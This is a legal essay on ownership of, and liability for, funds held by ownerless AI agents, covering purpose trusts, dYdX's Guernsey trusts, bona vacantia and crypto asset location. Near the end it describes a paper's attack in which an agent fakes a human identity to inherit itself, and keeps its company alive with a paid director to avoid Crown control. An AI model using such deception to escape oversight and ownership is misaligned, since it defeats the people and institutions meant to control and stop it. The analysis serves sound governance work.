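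*Non charitable purpose trusts in the Channel Islands* (Heape, 2008) regards *Re Astor's Settlement Trusts* (1952) as the most comprehensive account of the principle. The settlement devoted income from shares in The Observer's company to purposes such as "the preservation of the independence and integrity of newspapers". Mr Justice Roxburgh held these trusts invalid because they were uncertain and nobody could enforce them. He also disliked the prospect of large private funds "which no court and no department of state can control", a phrase that fairly describes an ownerless agent's wallet.

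Charities are the main exception, because the Attorney General can sue on the public's behalf. A trust to run an agent that tutors schoolchildren for free might be charitable, but a trust to run a trading bot would not be. English courts have also upheld a few trusts for looking after animals, maintaining graves and saying private masses, generally for no more than 21 years. A trust to pay an agent's running costs would somewhat resemble a trust to feed a horse, but judges treat these cases as anomalies and have been unwilling to add to them.

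*Re Denley's Trust Deed* (1969) relaxed the beneficiary principle. A company had transferred land to trustees for use as a sports ground, mainly by its employees. Mr Justice Goff upheld the trust because the employees benefited directly enough to enforce it in court. On this reading, the principle invalidates only trusts for purposes that are "abstract or impersonal". A trust to run a translation agent for the staff of a named hospital might be valid, since the staff could enforce it, but a trust simply to keep a trading agent in business would still fail.

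Crawford (2026), in *Trust Law's Beneficiary Problem*, argues that the beneficiary principle was always a way to enforce trusts, by ensuring that someone with a legal claim could monitor the trustee. If so, a legislature can allow trusts without a beneficiary as long as it provides another monitor.

### An enforcer in the beneficiary's place

Several offshore jurisdictions and American states have passed statutes allowing purpose trusts. These usually replace the beneficiary with an *enforcer*, a person appointed to hold the trustee to the terms of the trust.

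The Cayman Islands introduced their version in 1997 under the name Special Trusts Alternative Regime, or STAR. Under Part VIII of the *Trusts Law (2020 Revision)*, a STAR trust can serve persons, purposes or both, if the purposes are lawful and not contrary to public policy. The settlor must opt in by written declaration. Only an enforcer can then sue to have the trust carried out, and people who receive money from it cannot unless they are also enforcers. An enforcer can inspect the trust's documents, demand information, and pursue the trustee for a breach as a beneficiary normally would. If no suitable enforcer is left, the trustee must apply to the court within 30 days, and commits an offence by knowingly failing to do so.

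Jersey has allowed non-charitable purpose trusts since 1996, and Guernsey followed in 2007 with a law closely modelled on Jersey's. In both islands the deed must provide for an enforcer and for a successor, and the enforcer cannot also be the trustee. Without these provisions the trust is invalid, which Heape considers needlessly drastic because a court could appoint someone instead.

Most American states have adopted some version of the Uniform Trust Code, a model statute. Section 409 permits non-charitable purpose trusts but limits their enforcement to 21 years. The Delaware Code's more permissive *Trust for other noncharitable purposes* (2019) validates a trust for any declared purpose "that is not impossible of attainment". Under the 2019 text, the Court of Chancery appoints an enforcer if the deed names none or the last one is no longer serving. Delaware amended the section in 2025,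 according to Northern Trust, a bank that administers trusts there.

| Regime | Maximum duration | Who may enforce | Licensed trustee needed? | What happens to money the purpose no longer needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayman STAR trust | None | Only enforcers appointed under the deed or by the court | Yes | The court adapts the purpose if it can; otherwise the trustee treats the trust as having failed |
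| Guernsey and Jersey | None | The enforcer | No, but the islands regulate professional trustees | The court can approve a new purpose; otherwise it goes where the deed directs or back to the settlor |
| Uniform Trust Code, section 409 | 21 years | A person named in the deed or appointed by a court | No | It returns to the settlor or the settlor's successors, unless the deed provides otherwise |
| Delaware, section 3556 | None for most property | A person named in the deed or appointed by the Court of Chancery | No | The court can adapt the purpose |

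Duration matters more for an agent than for a horse or a grave, because a self-supporting agent's fund could keep growing. Crawford wants limits on how long purpose trusts can last and how much property they can hold. The Uniform Trust Code has a mild cap. If an agent needs $2,000 a year for computing and its fund has grown to $500,000, a court can decide that the fund holds more than its purpose requires, and the excess then normally returns to the settlor. A suitably drafted Cayman or Delaware trust for the same agent could keep accumulating for centuries.

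The licensing rule would help a claimant, because a company with an office and a licence is easy to sue. A STAR trust must have a trust company among its trustees, unless the court or regulations allow otherwise. A person who knowingly runs a STAR trust without one risks up to five years in prison. The trustee must keep a record at the company's office in the islands of the trust's terms, its trustees, enforcers and settlors, the property it holds at each year end, and every payment it makes. The record is not public, but a court could order the company to produce it.

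An English owner could choose one of these foreign laws for the trust, but Heape noted in 2008 that it was unresolved whether courts in places such as England would recognise an offshore purpose trust.

### A trust designed for an agent

The trader in the earlier example, who put an agent's wallet into an LLC, could instead give the money to a trust company in the Cayman Islands to hold as trustee. The deed would state that the trust's purpose is to run the agent within a written mandate, which sets the markets it may trade in, how much it may risk and what it must report. The trustee would keep most of the money in its own wallet and regularly send the agent a small allowance. An enforcer would receive the accounts and the agent's logs. Under the deed, either the trustee or the enforcer could suspend the agent, and the trustee would have to suspend it after, for example, a 20 per cent loss.

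If the trader then died, very little would change. The trust company would still hold title to the money and could be sued. Someone would still have a duty to watch the agent, and the deed would specify who had the authority to stop it. Neither attribution nor veil-piercing achieves this. A trust could also fix the problem with Shawn Bayern's memberless LLC. The trustee would become its member, so the 90-day limit would never start to run.

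*No Human Required* (2026), a post by OpenLaws, which sells legal services for OpenClaw agents, goes further. It proposes a trust for "operating and maintaining an autonomous AI agent", perhaps with an LLC underneath, and calls the result an entity with no human owner. But it also tells readers to appoint a trustee and an enforcer. The trustee would own the trust's property, including any stake in the LLC, and owe duties for as long as the trust lasted. Anyone who takes the proposal seriously will want to control the agent, or at least be able to switch it off.

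A professional trustee's fees could consume the income of a small agent, such as the one that earned about $200 in a week from blog posts. Purpose trusts are more realistic for agents with substantial funds, and those agents can also do more damage.

### What dYdX did with its trusts

No purpose trust is known to hold funds for an AI agent, but organisations have used purpose trusts for other property meant to have no ordinary owner. Meta funds its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions, through a non-charitable purpose trust. The Oversight Board (2023) published an amendment naming a Delaware trust company as the original corporate trustee. Purpose trusts can also own whole businesses. The Oregon State Bar (2025) describes their use in steward-ownership, where the people who run a company do not profit directly from its earnings. Because section 409 was too restrictive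 for this, Oregon passed a separate statute in 2019.

The closest precedent is dYdX, a decentralised cryptocurrency exchange whose token holders vote on how to spend a common treasury. They gave a committee of eight money to award as grants. The committee kept it in a multi-signature wallet, which requires several key-holders to sign each payment. This arrangement had no legal form, so each committee member risked personal liability, and it was unclear whether the token holders could get the money back.

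The dYdX Foundation's *Legal Framework for Non-U.S. Trusts in DAOs* (2022) proposed a Guernsey purpose trust. The committee members would become trustees of the money they already controlled, and an enforcer would be entitled to information about their spending and conflicts of interest. The token holders could vote to replace the trustees or the enforcer, change the purpose, or end the trust. They could never direct its assets back to themselves, since that might have made them its owners for US tax purposes. The foundation preferred Guernsey to the Cayman Islands because the committee could serve there without a licensed trust company or government approval.

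The token holders approved the plan almost unanimously in March 2022. The proposal, *Implement a Guernsey Purpose Trust for the dYdX Grants Program (DGP)* (reveriegov.eth, 2022), made the eight committee members trustees and the firm Reverie enforcer. The trust received about $752,000 in tokens, according to Blockworks' *What Is a SubDAO?* That December the token holders set up a second trust, for operations, with 225,000 tokens. The dYdX Foundation's *Exploring the dYdX Operations subDAO's near future* (2023) lists an enforcer and three trustees, one of which was Reverie Reserves, LLC, so the Reverie name appeared as enforcer of one trust and as a trustee of the other.

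The trusts gave the DAO people who could sign contracts and open bank accounts. A claimant might still have struggled to find them, because the model deed identified trustees and enforcers by Twitter handles, email addresses and Ethereum addresses instead of physical addresses. However, Guernsey law required them to sign the deed in ink.

Neither trust was meant for a DAO whose members had lost interest. The trustees could remove the enforcer, or one another, only when the token holders asked them to. If the token holders stopped voting, the trustees could not use these powers, and anyone who wanted a change would have to ask the Guernsey court.

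dYdX has since moved away from the trust form. In 2024 its token holders voted to dissolve the operations trust and replace it with a Cayman foundation company, The Block's *dYdX to set up legal entity in Cayman Islands, scrap existing treasury* (2024) reports. A later proposal from the dYdX Foundation asked them to dissolve another Guernsey trust, which ran a grants programme, and transfer its assets to a company called dYdX Grants Ltd. Unlike a trust, a foundation company is a legal person, and it can exist without shareholders. Walkers' *Cayman Islands Foundation Companies* (2024), from an offshore law firm, presents it as the leading vehicle for DAOs, but concedes that Cayman courts have not yet tested its protection against personal liability.

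dYdX's experience shows that a trust can hold crypto assets under a defined purpose. It is weaker evidence about agents, since human trustees held the keys and made every payment, and the token holders were still around to supervise them.

### Who pays when the agent does harm

Because a trust is not a person, its debts are the trustee's own. Under English law, a trustee who signs a contract owes the full price even if the trust fund is too small to cover it, unless the contract provides otherwise. A trustee who commits a tort, such as negligence, while running the trust is also personally liable. But trustees have an *indemnity*, a right to take money from the fund to meet liabilities they properly incurred. An unpaid creditor can sometimes claim through this indemnity, but gets no better right to the fund than the trustee had.

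Suppose a trustee's agent cheats a customer out of £200,000 when the fund holds £50,000. If the trustee is liable but acted properly, the customer can recover the full sum from the trustee, who takes £50,000 from the fund and bears the other £150,000. If the trustee let the agent break its mandate, the trustee may lose its indemnity from the fund. The customer could then be unable to claim on the fund through that indemnity and would depend on the trustee's own wealth. In both cases, the customer is more likely to be paid in full if the trustee is a large trust company than if it is a retired friend of the settlor.

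The customer must first show that the trustee is liable for what the agent did. The rules of attribution apply to trustees as to anyone else, and a trustee who runs an agent has clearly "used" it under California's statute. An owner who sets up a trust therefore provides the identifiable defendant those rules require.

Several statutes protect trustees at the expense of creditors. Under section 1010 of the Uniform Trust Code, a trustee who discloses that role in a contract is generally not personally liable on it, and is liable for torts committed in running the trust only if personally at fault. Creditors can still sue the trustee in that role, but any judgment can be paid only from the fund. If the trustee had supervised the agent with care, the cheated customer would get at most £50,000.

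Guernsey and Jersey have a similar limit for dealings where the other party knows it is dealing with a trustee. The dYdX Foundation's framework relies on this limit and advises trustees to tell everyone they deal with that they are acting as trustees. An agent trading from an anonymous wallet would not normally do this, so its trustee might lose the protection. That would be good for the customer, but a careful trustee would insist that the agent identify the trust in every deal.

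The model deed also excuses trustees from liability for losses to the fund, except losses caused by fraud, wilful misconduct or gross negligence. This clause governs what the trustees owe the trust, and it should not bind an outsider harmed by the agent who never agreed to it.

### Whom the enforcer protects

An enforcer's duty is to make sure the trustee carries out the trust's purpose. If that purpose is to keep an agent trading, compensating customers works against it, because every payment leaves less money to trade with. The enforcer may therefore have good reason to stop the trustee from settling claims too generously.

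A deed could make compensation for the agent's victims one of the trust's purposes. In a STAR trust, the victims would then count as beneficiaries, but only an enforcer could enforce that purpose, so they would have to sue the trustee as ordinary creditors. The position in Guernsey would be less certain. Heape gives the example of a trust "for the cultural education of my grandchildren", where the grandchildren and the enforcer might dispute which of them had the right to sue. A trust for an agent's victims could cause the same dispute, but the victims could at least argue that they had that right.

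The enforcer may also do very little. Heape observes that every such regime relies mainly on the trustee to act against a failing enforcer, and compares this to expecting a company to dismiss its auditor for being too lenient. Nothing in the Channel Islands' laws stopped a trustee's associate from becoming enforcer. Heape proposes replacing enforcers after a fixed period, before they become too close to the trustee, as many countries do with auditors.

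Chambers' *STAR Trusts* reports that in *AA v JTC (Cayman) Limited* (2024), the Cayman court confirmed that the enforcer of a STAR trust may ask the court to approve a momentous decision. Shutting down a profitable agent because its methods looked dishonest could well qualify.

### Could the agent be its own trustee?

Bloomberg Government's *OpenClaw Raises Questions on AI Agents Acting as Trustees* (2026), a commentary by Winston Ma, points out that OpenClaw agents already resemble trustees in that they use their own judgment, pursue somebody else's interests and have standing authority to act. But an agent cannot hold title or be sued, and its supposed duty of loyalty is only a system prompt, the text that instructs the model how to behave. A court can order a trustee to repay money or remove the trustee from office, but it cannot do either to a prompt.

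Under Jersey's Trusts Law (1984), a trust exists when a "person" holds property for somebody else or for a purpose. That person can be a company but not an AI agent. Somebody might try to get round this by appointing a company controlled by software. The licensing requirement makes that difficult in the Cayman Islands. In Delaware or Guernsey, the obstacle would be the law on companies and professional trustees.

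*Once Removed* (2025), a podcast from the law firm McGuireWoods, considers a more modest role for AI, in which a program trained on the settlor's wishes would make a trust's decisions after the settlor's death. A human trustee could probably use such a program for advice, but letting it decide is harder to fit into existing law. American trustees were once largely forbidden to delegate investment decisions, and *From Prudent Man to Prudent Machine* describes how the law came to permit it. Under section 807 of the Uniform Trust Code, a trustee may delegate to an agent but must take reasonable care to choose it, define its task and review its work. A trustee who does this is not liable to the trust for the agent's mistakes, and the agent owes the trust a duty of care.

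This exchange works when the delegate is an investment firm. If a court treated an AI program as the delegate, the trustee might escape liability even though the program could owe nothing in return. It would be safer to treat the program as a tool the trustee uses to make decisions, so that the trustee answers for them. A settlor can deliberately create a similar gap by giving investment decisions to a separate director who relies on AI. In many places, according to an article in the Family Wealth Report, the director owes no fiduciary duty and the law excuses the trustee for obeying the director. The article calls the result a "fiduciary vacuum". The deed of a trust for an agent should therefore make the trustee responsible for supervising the agent and exclude any such excuse.

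### Getting the money into the trust

A trust needs a settlor, the person who creates it. Guernsey and Jersey law require certainty about the intention to create the trust, the property and the purposes, and Walkers' *Bridging the Gap* (2022) warns that it can be difficult to identify the settlor even when a DAO supplies the money. When an agent has no owner, there may be nobody who could be the settlor, since the agent itself cannot be. The Cayman and Jersey statutes also do not validate a transfer of property that the settlor neither owned nor had the power to dispose of, so a developer could not use a trust to take over strangers' tokens.

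A Cayman trustee who accepted a feral agent's wallet would also take a personal risk. The trustee must record who the settlor is. It is a crime to accept property for a STAR trust without taking steps to ensure that the settlor, or the person acting for the settlor, understands who will be able to enforce it. If nobody can be identified, the trustee cannot record a settlor or tell anyone who can enforce the trust.

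Purpose trusts mainly suit owners who plan ahead, and these owners are less likely to leave an agent without an owner. A legislature could go further and impose a trust on an agent's funds when its owner disappears. English law similarly makes the administrators hold the estate on trust when a person dies without a will. A law for agents would have to name a trustee, presumably a public official, and give that official some way to find the agent's wallet.

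The trustee would also need the key. According to Carey Olsen's *A guide to non-charitable purpose trusts in Guernsey* (2017), a purpose trust comes into being when assets vest in the trustees. The dYdX trustees had no difficulty because they already held the keys to the multisig. Walkers' *Multisig Purpose Trusts* (2025) describes Guernsey trusts whose main purpose is to carry out a key-holder's functions, such as executing transactions securely. But if an agent generated its own key inside a trusted execution environment, as TEE_HEE did, a deed might give the trustee title to the wallet without the power to move its funds, and the trustee could be liable for an agent it could not restrain.

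An owner can largely avoid this by having the trustee hold the main wallet, or by giving the agent a key that the trustee can revoke. Even then, the agent could open other wallets and keep its profits there. The trustee would probably have title to those profits, because they came from trust money, but would first have to find out that they existed.

### When the trust fails

If a trust is void, or its purpose ends with money left over, English law normally requires the trustee to hold the property for the settlor, the person who provided it. This arrangement is called a *resulting trust*. Jersey's statute has the same rule for invalid trusts. Each person who supplied property counts as the settlor of what they supplied. If a settlor has died, the property goes to the personal representative, who administers the estate.

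If an owner tried to set up a trust for a trading agent under English law, the purpose trust would usually be void from the start, and the money would still belong to the owner. The owner's creditors could then claim it, and the owner's heirs would also benefit. A better deed would take effect under a law that allows purpose trusts and would name a recipient for any surplus. The dYdX Foundation suggested a charity as a fallback if the token holders failed to choose a recipient.

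A resulting trust is much less useful when the settlor is unknown. English judges have met this problem with public collections. In *Re Gillingham Bus Disaster Fund* (1958), people had given money after a bus killed a group of marine cadets, and the trustees received more than they could use. Many donors were anonymous, but the judge held that the surplus still belonged to them. In *Re West Sussex Constabulary's Widows, Children and Benevolent (1930) Fund Trusts* (1971), Mr Justice Goff, who had also decided *Denley*, disagreed about money from collecting boxes. He held that people who drop coins into a box do not expect them back and so give up any claim to the money.

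The strangers who sent Lobstar Wilde its tokens were in a similar position. If they had sent them to a trustee and the trust had then failed, under the *Gillingham* approach the trustee would have held the tokens for donors known only by their wallet addresses. The trustee could at least have returned the tokens to those addresses, which nobody can do with coins from a collecting box. Under the *West Sussex* approach, the donors would have had no claim, and the tokens would have gone to the Crown as ownerless property.

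## The view that ownerless funds belong to the state: bona vacantia

In English law, property that belongs to nobody else passes to the Crown under the rule of *bona vacantia*, Latin for "vacant goods". In practice it goes to the government, and the Bona Vacantia Division's *Accounts for the Crown's Nominee for the year ended 31 March 2024* name the Treasury as the recipient of the income. On this view, money held by an ownerless AI agent is public money.

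The rule exists because nobody can sell ownerless property with good title or sue the person who takes it, and anyone who wants it has to take it before someone else does. A default owner prevents that race, and the state is an obvious choice because it does not die or disappear.

### Where the Crown's claim comes from

The Treasury Solicitor, a government lawyer, collects bona vacantia in England and Wales. According to the Government Legal Department's *Bona Vacantia*, it consists of the estates of people who die without a will or known kin, the assets of dissolved companies, and "other various ownerless goods".

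The rule for companies is the broadest. Under section 1012 of the *Companies Act 2006*, everything a company owned immediately before it was dissolved belongs to the Crown, except property it held on trust for someone else. Nobody has to make a claim or even know that the property exists. The Duke of Cornwall and the Duchy of Lancaster take the Crown's place in their own territories, so if an agent's company had its office in Truro, the money the agent still trades with could belong to the Duke.

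When a person dies without a will, relatives inherit in a fixed order, and the Crown takes the estate only if no entitled relative exists. Whoever administers the estate must pay the dead person's debts first. Customers whom an agent cheated while its owner was alive therefore rank ahead of the Crown if they have a valid claim against the owner.

The Crown's remaining claims are much narrower. They include the surplus from some failed trusts and a few old categories such as unclaimed shipwreck, but not all lost or discarded property. Scotland's version of the rule also covers abandoned property and the assets of missing persons.

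Bona vacantia therefore applies to fewer ownerless agents than its name suggests. A dead trader's wallet may belong to a cousin in Australia, and a trader who is alive and hiding still owns the wallet. If the creator has publicly renounced the agent, as the builders of TEE_HEE did for a week, it is doubtful whether the Crown has any claim.

*Escheat* is a separate doctrine about land. In theory the Crown is the ultimate lord of all land in England, so a freehold reverts to it when the title ends. Estates Gazette's *What is the effect on a freehold title that has been extinguished* says that this happens automatically when the Crown gives up a dissolved company's freehold, and that the Crown takes on responsibilities only if it takes possession of the land or starts managing it. A Northern Irish judge, in *In Matter of Carrowreagh Management Company Limited* (2018), called the two doctrines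 "arcane and complex". Escheat could apply to the building that houses an agent's servers, but not to the agent's wallet. Americans use the word more loosely, including for state schemes that take custody of dormant accounts.

### Whether a token is property

The Crown can take the contents of a wallet only if they are property. English law traditionally recognised two kinds of personal property. A *thing in possession* is a physical object, and a *thing in action* is a right, such as a debt, that its holder can enforce only by suing. Bitcoin is neither, because it has no physical form and nobody owes its holder anything. Yang (2025), in *The Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025*, calls this a longstanding problem.

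Under a single section of the *Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025*, in force in England, Wales and Northern Ireland since 2 December 2025, a thing can be property even if it belongs to neither of the traditional categories. Judges had been moving towards this view for years, but no higher court had ruled on the point. The Law Commission's *The Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025 has received Royal Assent* explains that the Act removes the resulting doubt.

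The Act does not list anything that counts as property, so the courts must decide what belongs in the new third category and what rights go with it. McCay points out in *Digital assets, personal property and categorisation* that the category consists of whatever the other two leave out. Its limits are uncertain because lawyers disagree about how far things in action extend.

A court would almost certainly treat an agent's bitcoin or ether as property. A stablecoin would be property too, though it might count as a thing in action because the issuer owes the holder money. The private key may not be property, because it is only a number and English courts have generally refused to treat pure information as property. The Crown could therefore own the tokens in a wallet without owning the key needed to move them.

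### A dissolved company's wallet

Suppose a trader in Leeds puts an agent's wallet, which holds tokens worth £300,000, into an English company and then dies. The agent keeps trading, but nobody files the company's accounts. The registrar of companies sends letters, gets no answer and strikes the company off the register, which dissolves it. The tokens immediately become the Crown's. Any profits the agent later makes with them presumably do too, though the Act covers only what the company had before it was dissolved.

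Along with the tokens, the Crown gets the benefit of the company's contracts, which could include the rental of the agent's server, and any copyright the company held in the agent's code. The department offers to sell intellectual property at market value, without guaranteeing title, according to another of its guides, *Buy intellectual property (BVC8)*. A competitor could buy the copyright in the code while the agent was still running it.

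The company's debts do not pass to the Crown. According to the Government Legal Department's *Bona vacantia dissolved companies (BVC1)*, dissolution normally extinguishes them.

The Treasury Solicitor will not hear about the wallet unless somebody reports it, and anyone may do so. The department's guide covers "any asset", and its examples include bank accounts, tax refunds and trademarks but not cryptoassets. Once officials know about an asset, they normally sell it at full market value or disclaim it, which means giving it up.

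Selling the wallet would be difficult. The department does not take formal possession of assets before it sells them, so the buyer would receive title to £300,000 in tokens that only the agent could move, and few people would pay much for that.

The Crown is more likely to disclaim the property. It has three years to do so, starting when the Treasury Solicitor first learns that the property may have passed to the Crown. Anyone with an interest in the property can demand a decision, and the Crown then normally has 12 months to disclaim. The Government Legal Department usually disclaims property that has a low value, carries potential liabilities, or is the subject of a dispute or lawsuit. Money held by an agent that has cheated its customers could easily meet all of these descriptions, so the Crown is most likely to keep money held by agents that nobody is complaining about.

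After a disclaimer, the law treats the property as never having passed to the Crown, and the company's own rights in it end. A court can then transfer the property to somebody who claims an interest in it. This could help a victim who can trace stolen coins into the wallet, but not a customer to whom the company merely owed money, since a debt gives no interest in any particular asset. If nobody applies, the tokens may have no owner, which is what the bona vacantia rule is meant to prevent.

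### Bringing the company back

Suppose the Leeds agent cheats a customer out of £200,000 two years after the company is dissolved. The company no longer exists, and the Crown owns the tokens but doesn't owe the debt. The customer can, however, ask a court to restore the company to the register. Those who can apply under section 1029 of the *Companies Act 2006* include creditors, anyone with a potential legal claim against the company, and anyone who would have had a contract with it if it had not been dissolved.

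The court can restore a struck-off company if it was still in business when it was struck off, or if restoration would be just. The agent's uninterrupted trading would be useful evidence that the company was still in business. Once restored, the company counts as having existed all along, so the customer can argue that the agent was trading on the company's behalf when it committed the fraud. The tokens belong to the company again, and a liquidator can use them to pay its creditors if someone can obtain the key. Estates Gazette reports a case in which the court thought it just to restore a company so that a secured creditor could have the company's property sold.

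Restoration cancels the Crown's ownership and so gives victims a defendant with money. Neither attribution nor veil-piercing could do this for an agent whose founder had died or vanished. Restoration has several limits, however.

- **Time.** The customer must apply within six years of the dissolution. Only claims for personal injury escape this limit, and most harm by a trading agent will be financial. Somebody whom the agent cheats in the seventh year is too late.
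- **An earlier sale.** The Crown may sell the tokens even though the company might later return. Under section 1034, the buyer keeps them and the Crown pays the company what it received, minus costs. If the Treasury Solicitor sold the tokens for £300,000 and their price then rose tenfold, the creditors would still have only £300,000 to share. If the price collapsed, they would be better off.
- **An earlier disclaimer.** A Scottish company called Prestwick lost its lease this way. The Crown's representative disclaimed the lease, and a former director then had the company restored and argued that everything was as before. The Law Society of Scotland's *Restoration riddle* reports that the appeal court disagreed, because the disclaimer had ended Prestwick's rights for good. CMS's *The effect of dissolution and disclaimer on property rights* explains that the judges let the Act's special rules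 on property override the general effect of restoration.

The English provisions on disclaimer use much the same words as the Scottish ones. If an English court applied the same reasoning to a crypto wallet, one official could destroy the creditors' best chance of payment by disclaiming a troublesome asset. A victim who learns of the wallet should therefore apply for restoration before the Treasury Solicitor disclaims it.

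If a company can't be restored, the department can make a discretionary grant. *Apply for a discretionary grant (company can't be restored) (CB3)* says that nobody has a right to a grant, that only one can be made per company, and that the money usually comes from sums the department has already received. The government's general guide, *Claiming money or property from a dissolved company*, suggests grants for former shareholders and restoration for creditors.

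### The case for a public owner

The Crown has to show only that the company dissolved or that the trader left no heirs, whereas a claimant who wants to pierce the corporate veil has to find a person and prove deceit or something close to it. Unlike a purpose trust, bona vacantia does not require anyone to plan in advance. The Crown also has a public address and published procedures, and will still exist in 50 years.

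The rule also removes one reason for a founder to abandon a company. Under the Companies Act, a founder who lets a company lapse and leaves its debts behind loses its funds as well. A founder with a copy of the key could still move the tokens, but would be taking the Crown's property. If a dissolved company's money instead belonged to whoever still had the key, the founder could escape the debts and keep the funds.

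This argument is weaker against a founder who never used a company. Living people do not lose their property by staying silent, so a founder who set up the agent anonymously still legally owns its wallet. Parliament could provide that an agent's funds pass to the state if nobody comes forward within, say, three years. The founder would then have to choose between answering for the agent and losing the money. A state claim might discourage others from trying to capture the agent.

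### An owner without duties

The Crown takes the property without taking responsibility for what the agent did. The attribution rules do not make the Crown the wrongdoer, because it did not build the agent or switch it on. The Government Legal Department says it cannot pay a dissolved company's liabilities, or manage or insure its property. It also does not help with problems where there is no value for the Crown.

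These rules don't require officials to supervise an agent or shut it down, and they give officials some reason not to intervene. Under the Crown Proceedings Act 1947, the Crown is not liable in tort merely because property has passed to it automatically, but it can be liable for what happens after it takes possession or control. Under section 1013 of the Companies Act 2006, the Crown can also lose its right to disclaim property by taking possession of it. An official who moved an agent's tokens to a government wallet to stop the agent trading might therefore make the Crown responsible for an asset it could otherwise have refused.

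Those rules are reasonable for a derelict garage, where the public should not have to pay for repairs just because a company failed. They are less suited to an AI agent, which can keep entering into contracts and causing losses during the three years in which officials may consider a disclaimer, and for as long afterwards as it can pay for its server.

Parliament could change this fairly simply by requiring the Treasury Solicitor to try to stop any agent whose funds pass to the Crown, and to pay the agent's victims before the Treasury receives anything. Heirless estates already work similarly, since creditors are paid before the Crown. The Treasury Solicitor would still need either the key or the cooperation of whoever hosts the agent, which is the harder problem.

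### Where the wallet is

The Crown's claim also depends on where the property is, so somebody has to decide where a token is located. The Government Legal Department does not deal with foreign assets, though it may deal with assets in England and Wales that belonged to a foreign company. The Isle of Man Government's *Property of Dissolved Companies* explains that the island's claim to a Manx company's property abroad may depend on the law of the place where the property is.

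English courts usually decide who owns a thing by the law of the place where it is, the *lex situs*. A token's record exists on thousands of computers worldwide, so judges have used the owner's location instead. In *Ion Science v Persons Unknown* (2020), the court accepted that there was a good arguable case that bitcoin is located where its owner is domiciled, roughly the owner's permanent home. Ogier notes that another judge reaffirmed this in *D'Aloia v Persons Unknown* (2022). In *Tulip Trading Ltd v Bitcoin Association for BSV* (2022), a case about a Seychelles company's bitcoin, Mrs Justice Falk doubted that domicile was the only test and suggested the owner's residence. The National Law Review interprets her judgment as a preference for residence.

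Either test is circular for an ownerless wallet, because the Crown owns the tokens only if they are in England, and they are in England only if their owner is. A court could avoid this by asking where the *last* owner was. This works well for the Leeds company, whose domicile is the country that registered it, and for a dead trader with a known address. It doesn't work if nobody ever knew who the owner was. If strangers sent the tokens, the last identifiable owners might be hundreds of donors in dozens of countries.

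A Canadian court has used a different test. LegalReader's *Crypto's "Location" Problem* (2026) describes *Iakovlev v Epayments Systems*, in which an investor tried to sue in Ontario over the collapse of a crypto platform. The court held that the assets were on servers in the European Union and dismissed the claim for lack of jurisdiction. This test does not need an owner, so it suits an agent with an account at an exchange. An agent that holds its own keys has no such platform. A court could perhaps look for the machine that stores the key, but an agent can move to another country in minutes or keep copies in several.

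The Law Commission's consultation paper, *Digital assets and (electronic) trade documents in private international law* (2025), calls disputes over highly decentralised systems "omniterritorial" because they have links with everywhere at once. Lehmann (2025), in *Digital Assets and PIL*, calls the idea groundbreaking. The Law Commission suggests that courts should no longer have to choose one country's law in such cases, and should instead reach a just result by considering matters such as what the parties could legitimately expect and the rules of the network they joined. It also proposes a new court order to help victims of fraud or hacking find out who has their tokens. It planned to publish its final recommendations in 2026.

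The proposal would help most in disputes between two private parties. It is less clear how a judge would use it to choose between two governments, neither of which joined the network or had any expectations about the wallet.

### When two states claim the money

English courts have already had to decide which of two governments should receive property. Eloisa Hernandez Maldonado died in Spain in 1924 without relatives who could inherit, leaving stocks and shares in England worth £31,515. Spanish law made the Spanish state her heir, but the Treasury Solicitor argued that the shares were ownerless and belonged to the Crown. In *Re Maldonado* (1953), the Court of Appeal decided for Spain because it was a true heir, which meant the property had never been ownerless and the Crown had no claim to it.

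English courts had earlier ruled against Austria and Turkey on similar facts. They read those countries' laws as letting the state seize ownerless property rather than inherit it, and the Crown had the better claim to ownerless property in England. So the outcome depends on how the foreign country has framed its claim.

This distinction matters more for a crypto wallet than it did for English shares. English law normally distributes a dead person's movable property by the law of that person's domicile, wherever the property is. If a trader from Madrid dies without relatives and leaves an agent running, a state that inherits can claim the wallet without proving where the tokens are, while a state that claims them as ownerless property has to locate them first. The Crown takes heirless estates as bona vacantia, so it would have the weaker kind of claim to a wallet abroad. *Maldonado* doesn't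 help when the owner is unknown, because the court has no domicile to start from.

Britain and China have a similar rivalry over much more money in a current proceeds-of-crime case. British authorities hold bitcoin worth more than £5 billion that came from a fraud on Chinese investors. Law360's *Chinese Law To Govern Fraud Victims' £5B Bitcoin Claim* reports that a London court has ruled that Chinese law must decide whether the victims are owed a share, which improves Britain's chances of keeping the coins. The ruling, of 12 October 2026, did not decide who owns them. According to EconoTimes' *Tianjin Court Accepts Petition Seeking Confiscation of 61,896 Bitcoin (BTC) in Britain* (2026), a Chinese court has taken up prosecutors' request to confiscate the same coins and given possible claimants six months to come forward. Britain already has these coins, but if the money were held by an agent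 that keeps its own key, both governments might win in their own courts and still receive nothing.

### A commons for heirless agents

Blockchain software could in principle transfer control together with title, which the Treasury Solicitor cannot do. ERC-42424, the fictional standard in Hu and Fangting's paper, would transfer both. It extends a real proposal, ERC-7878, which lets the owner of tokens record a will on the Ethereum blockchain.

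When an owner dies or otherwise drops out, the designated heir has a limited time to claim the agent. If the heir does not, a community of verified humans votes on a new owner. If too few vote, the agent passes to a "governed commons", which Hu and Fangting call bona vacantia on-chain.

The design depends on whether the owner is dead and whether the heir is human, and a blockchain cannot detect either. Hu and Fangting used large language models to help them play both the standard's designers and its attackers. In one attack, criminals take a living owner's agents by bribing witnesses to declare the owner dead. In another, somebody hides a real death and keeps using the dead owner's keys. If the agents are valuable, the contract also gives the heir a reason to have the owner killed.

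The designers respond by requiring several independent witnesses, who lose a deposit if they lie. They also delay each transfer so that a living owner can cancel it. Hu and Fangting observe that each safeguard brings back an institution, such as a registrar or a court, that blockchains were supposed to make unnecessary.

In the last attack, an agent that obeys the rules uses hired people and false paperwork to pass off one of its own wallets as a verified human, then names this invented person as its heir. When the real owner dies, or bribed witnesses report a death, the agent inherits itself. Because the register shows a human owner, there is no vote and the commons never receives the agent. Stricter identity checks would make the attack more expensive but also make a convincing false identity more valuable.

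Hu and Fangting acknowledge a simpler weakness: compliance with the standard is voluntary, so a feral agent can omit it. They also leave open whether an heir may refuse an agent, and what happens to an agent that nobody will accept. The Crown's answer is to disclaim the agent, which leaves it running.

The self-inheritance attack would also work against ordinary bona vacantia. The Leeds wallet passed to the Crown because nobody filed the company's accounts. An agent could file the accounts itself and pay a person to serve as director. That person would complete the identity check required of UK company directors since November 2025. The registrar would then have no reason to strike the company off, so the Crown would not acquire the wallet.

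## The view that custodians should hand funds over: unclaimed-property law

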